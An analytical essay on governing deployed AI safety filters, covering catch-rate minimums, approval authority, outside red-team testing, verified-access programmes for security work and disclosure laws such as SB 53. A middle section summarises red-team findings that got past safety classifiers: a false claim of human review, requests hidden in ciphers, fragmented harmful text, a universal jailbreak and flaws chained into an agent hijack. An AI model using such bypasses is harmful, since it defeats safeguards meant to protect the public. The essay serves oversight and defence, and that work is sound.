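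Anthropic's 2025 filters had a cap on false positives instead of a floor on detection. If a new kind of attack makes the classifier less accurate, a filter with a cap misses more attacks, while a filter with a floor blocks more harmless requests. Users then complain, which is unpleasant for the company but lets it know that the classifier needs work.

A floor on the catch rate needs a margin for sampling error. To show with 95% confidence that a filter's true catch rate is at least 95%, the team can accept no more than 4 misses in a test of 200 harmful requests, or 38 in a test of 1,000. The team therefore needs a measured rate of 98% on the smaller test but only about 96% on the larger one. The lower requirement gives a company that dislikes false positives a reason to pay for the larger test.

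The floor should also rise as models improve, since the same catch rate gives less protection when each miss can do more harm.

New attack techniques can push a filter's real catch rate below the required floor even if nobody at the company changes the filter. Suppose the filter catches 96% of the attacks in its test set, but 30% of real attacks use newer techniques, and it catches only 70% of those. Its real catch rate is then about 88%, although the test result is still 96%. If engineers also train the classifier on the test requests, the measured rate will rise towards 100% and become almost meaningless.

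Maintainers can also get around a minimum catch rate by changing what counts as harmful. Suppose a filter must catch 95% of the harmful requests in a test but catches only 900 of 1,000. Of those 1,000 requests, 200 ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, and the filter misses 80 of them. If the company decides to permit such searches, 800 requests remain in the test and the filter catches 780 of them, or 97.5%. The filter now passes, although it hasn't changed. Anthropic did permit one kind of vulnerability search in September, though it had published no minimum that the change could have helped it meet. Publishing the catch rate under both the old and new definitions would show how much of a gain came from the change in definition.

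No large AI company seems to have published a numerical minimum for how well a deployed filter must perform. The closest equivalent is a qualitative standard in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires a system with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. People can reasonably disagree about whether a 90% catch rate is sufficient, and commercial pressure may lead them to think it is.

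Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the capability tests that Anthropic uses to decide whether a model needs stronger protection. He wanted to know how high Mythos 5.2 would have had to score to cross the next biological threshold. If nobody sets that score before the test, the company can decide afterwards what the result means.

### Who may approve a looser filter

A minimum filter standard holds only if the people who can lower it resist pressure to do so. Under separate authority, a manager responsible for growth can request a looser filter, but someone else must approve it, preferably someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on how many people use the product.

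OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

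The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can even halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's restructuring. OpenAI's business must consider only the company's mission when it makes decisions about safety and security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had used its authority to delay releases. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals were releasing new models, so safety reviews can evidently put the company at a disadvantage.

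This arrangement fits a release much better than a small change to a filter. If a team raises the threshold on a model that the public already uses, the model doesn't move to a new stage, so the change wouldn't trigger the review OpenAI describes. The committee might learn of it later, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would receive regular reports on monitoring after release. But because matters "may be reviewed" by the advisory group, somebody has to decide which ones go to it, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account who may change a deployed filter's threshold.

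Sending every adjustment to a board committee would be impractical, so a company needs a cutoff, but changes below the cutoff can add up without review. If the committee saw only changes that raised the number of misses by more than 20%, it would see none of the ten releases in the earlier example, each of which raised misses by 15%. If it instead measured each release against the last version it had approved, it would review the second one, because two releases together raise misses by about 32% (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32).

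Reporting lines matter too. After its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026, OpenAI put the safety department under a vice-president for research and safety, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may be right, because people who hear about a product a week before launch can do little except object. But one executive now answers for both research progress and safety. This leaves less separation than there could be, though it doesn't go as far as putting the sales department in charge of the filter's threshold.

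Reviewers outside the growth team can also be too cautious. If they get the blame for every miss and none for a wrong block, they will tend to keep the filter too strict, as websites do when they fear liability for other people's posts. A floor on the catch rate helps here as well, because the reviewers can control that floor and the definition of harm, and leave the product team free to make any change that meets both.

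### What outside testers can and can't do

Outside testers can find some of the misses that users don't report. They behave like attackers, except that they tell the company what worked.

The US and UK government institutes have done this for Anthropic's filters. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes tested several early versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, both before and after deployment. Anthropic gave them versions of the model with no protection, full protection and levels in between. A tester could first learn what the model would do without a filter and then work out how to get the same answer past one. Anthropic also showed them the classifier's scores, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close.

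The testers found weaknesses that ordinary users would be unlikely to report. An attacker could get past the classifier by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had reviewed the content. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or broke harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in context. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic problem that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching the single attack. A fixed test set wouldn't have contained most of these attacks, so testers like these are probably the best remedy for a stale test set.

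Outside testers also need time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's biological safeguards and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. If they had had only an afternoon before a release, they would have reported the flaws as harmless. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time.

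None of these testers seems able to stop a release. Both companies describe the work as voluntary, and neither mentions a veto. The tester reports a weakness, and the company decides whether to fix it before release. A company can also choose not to request a test. The published accounts cover new models and new classifier designs, not every later change to a threshold or rule.

Governments have the power that the testers lack. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with an order from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. But the order followed Amazon's report, not a scheduled test. Suspension is also a blunt measure, and officials are unlikely to use it over a catch rate that has slipped by three points.

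A newer kind of outside check gives testers access to a company's internal systems. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that study AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the groups can get source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. Testers with that access could check a filter's settings directly.

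OpenAI's outside evaluators will first assess models during training and internal use, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so for now they are not examining external filters. He welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Apollo's terms would suit a test of filters quite well. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. An outside tester of a filter would want at least this much freedom, since an employee's remark may be the only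 evidence that the threshold went up before a launch.

Even a good test goes out of date once the company changes a setting. To catch such changes, testers could return unannounced, through ordinary accounts, with a secret set of harmful requests. They would have to write new requests of the same difficulty each time, because the old ones would be in the company's logs, where an engineer might later use them as training examples without knowing where they came from. Writing new requests is expensive and hard to do well.

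### Verified access as a release valve

The people with the strongest complaints about a filter are often professionals whose work resembles an attack. Verified access removes their reason to complain at the start of the pressure loop, before their complaints become a metric that a manager wants to improve.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined two such schemes for security work. One was Project Glasswing, through which organisations that secure critical software had used the Mythos models. The other had given vetted security teams a less restrictive filter on Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models will keep conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work".

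The merged programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the tester has permission to test, and Specialized Access extends this to power grids, flight systems and similar targets. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results of Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, tried five times each, under the different settings.

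| Access | Trials with a block (of 50) | Trials that succeeded (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Nearly all of the protection here came from the filter. Under Defense Access, the model succeeded in all four trials that the filter didn't interrupt. Under Red Team Access it succeeded 68% of the time, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts its success rate with no safeguards at 67.6%, so the Red Team filter had almost no effect on these tasks. Anthropic still blocks some things at that tier, including the deployment of ransomware.

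So the protection depends on who gets in. Let a be the share of all harmful requests that come from verified accounts, and let r with a subscript stand for the catch rate in each group. The overall catch rate is

$$r = (1-a)\,r_{\text{general}} + a\,r_{\text{verified}}$$

A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests from general accounts and almost none from verified accounts catches about 93% overall if verified accounts send 2% of the harmful requests, and 85.5% if they send 10%. A test of the general filter would give 95% in both cases. A company that adopted a minimum catch rate would therefore have to include exempted accounts in the measurement. Otherwise, it could grant enough exemptions to push the overall rate below the minimum while still appearing to meet it.

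Access has widened. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations at its launch in April to about 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The other scheme began as a single, free programme for Opus and Sonnet only. According to its current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic now extends Defense Access on the Mythos models to individuals with an ordinary paid subscription, who verify their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. On Team plans, the access applies to every user in the organisation.

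A security firm can now apply to use the programme on behalf of its clients, or inside a product whose customers can't prompt the model directly. The help page lists the next step, use in products whose customers can prompt the model directly, as "not yet available".

Anthropic had always planned some of this widening. When it enlarged Glasswing, it said it intended to bring Mythos-level abilities to many more organisations, because no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. There is also a good case for the widening, since each vulnerability fixed leaves attackers one fewer to exploit, and Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

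The exemptions are also easier to reverse than the ones Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found in security rules, where a line in a file stayed until somebody deleted it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. It requires most participants to let it store their conversations so that it can look for misuse afterwards. It caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. From 15 December it will also require stronger login security for Defense Access, which matters because anyone who steals a verified account also gets its looser filter. But the help page doesn't mention an expiry date for approvals. If every approval lapsed after a year, somebody would have to decide whether the exemption still made sense.

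It is harder to say whether the programme has taken pressure off the general filter. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, released a month after the expansion, still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. Professionals who wanted to do either had to apply to the programme, which is how it should relieve pressure on the filter. The same release also loosened the general filter, but much of what it newly allowed could have been ordinary coding that it should never have blocked.

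The September change is harder to reconcile with this, because it allowed everyone to do a kind of vulnerability search that Anthropic had meant to reserve for people it trusted. The decision may have been sound, but verified access didn't keep this kind of work restricted. Verified access would be a more convincing protection if a company promised not to open reserved work to the general public until somebody had measured what the public could do with it.

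Biology has moved more slowly. In August, with professional biology still blocked on Fable, Anthropic said that it was building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described that programme as "recently expanded". OpenAI's programme is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers before granting access. Restricting access this tightly makes sense where one wrong approval could be catastrophic, but it leaves many honest biologists without access and still complaining about the general filter.

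Access can narrow as well as widen. In April OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Later in the year it opened a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a group of security customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If two companies compete for the same security firms, they may compete by making verification easier, and commercial pressure would then fall on the verification process instead of the filter's threshold.

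### What the law makes companies disclose

The protections described so far depend on promises that a company can usually withdraw. Law could make some of those promises binding, or at least make them harder to drop quietly.

California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

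Neither duty clearly applies when a company raises a filter's threshold without changing the model. The statute defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and an external filter isn't part of that. The company also doesn't need to change its framework if it promised only suitable safeguards, because that wording fits a catch rate of 80% as well as one of 95%. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't legally and knowingly claim that a weakened filter was as strong as before, but it could say nothing about the change.

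New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely. Like California's, its duties seem to apply to the published framework and the release of models, not to the settings of a deployed filter.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering a filter change. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the measures a developer can use to make a model safe. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and they should update it if they have reason to think something has materially undermined the explanation. A large fall in the filter's catch rate ought to qualify. But the developer has to notice the fall and judge it material, and the report goes to the regulator, so users and outside researchers might never hear about it.

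OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The company says that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment. OpenAI can therefore do a new assessment when a filter changes, but it doesn't promise to.

Older laws can apply to a company whose safeguards fail, though usually late. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims rest on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case concerns models that escaped during testing, not a filter on a product, and no court has ruled on the allegations.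 The same kind of claim could still apply to a company that advertised its filter as strong after weakening it.

It also suggests how hard it is to reconstruct such decisions afterwards. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than published information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the complaint is even partly right, an investigator could have great difficulty finding out why a threshold had moved two years earlier.

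A duty to report changes as they happen would avoid much of this. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage outside evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Such a duty could easily cover filter changes if the law named them. A short notice could list what changed, who approved it, and the catch rate and false-positive rate on the same requests before and after the change. An attacker would learn from it that the filter had become weaker, but not where.

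Until a legislature writes that duty into law, a company could get much of the effect by including a minimum catch rate in the framework it already has to publish. If a large developer commits to a 95% catch rate on a defined set of harms and then lets the rate fall to 90%, it violates its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. Lowering the number or narrowing the definition would very probably be a material change, which the developer must publicly justify within 30 days. The law gives companies little reason to commit to a number, since a vague promise is much harder to break.
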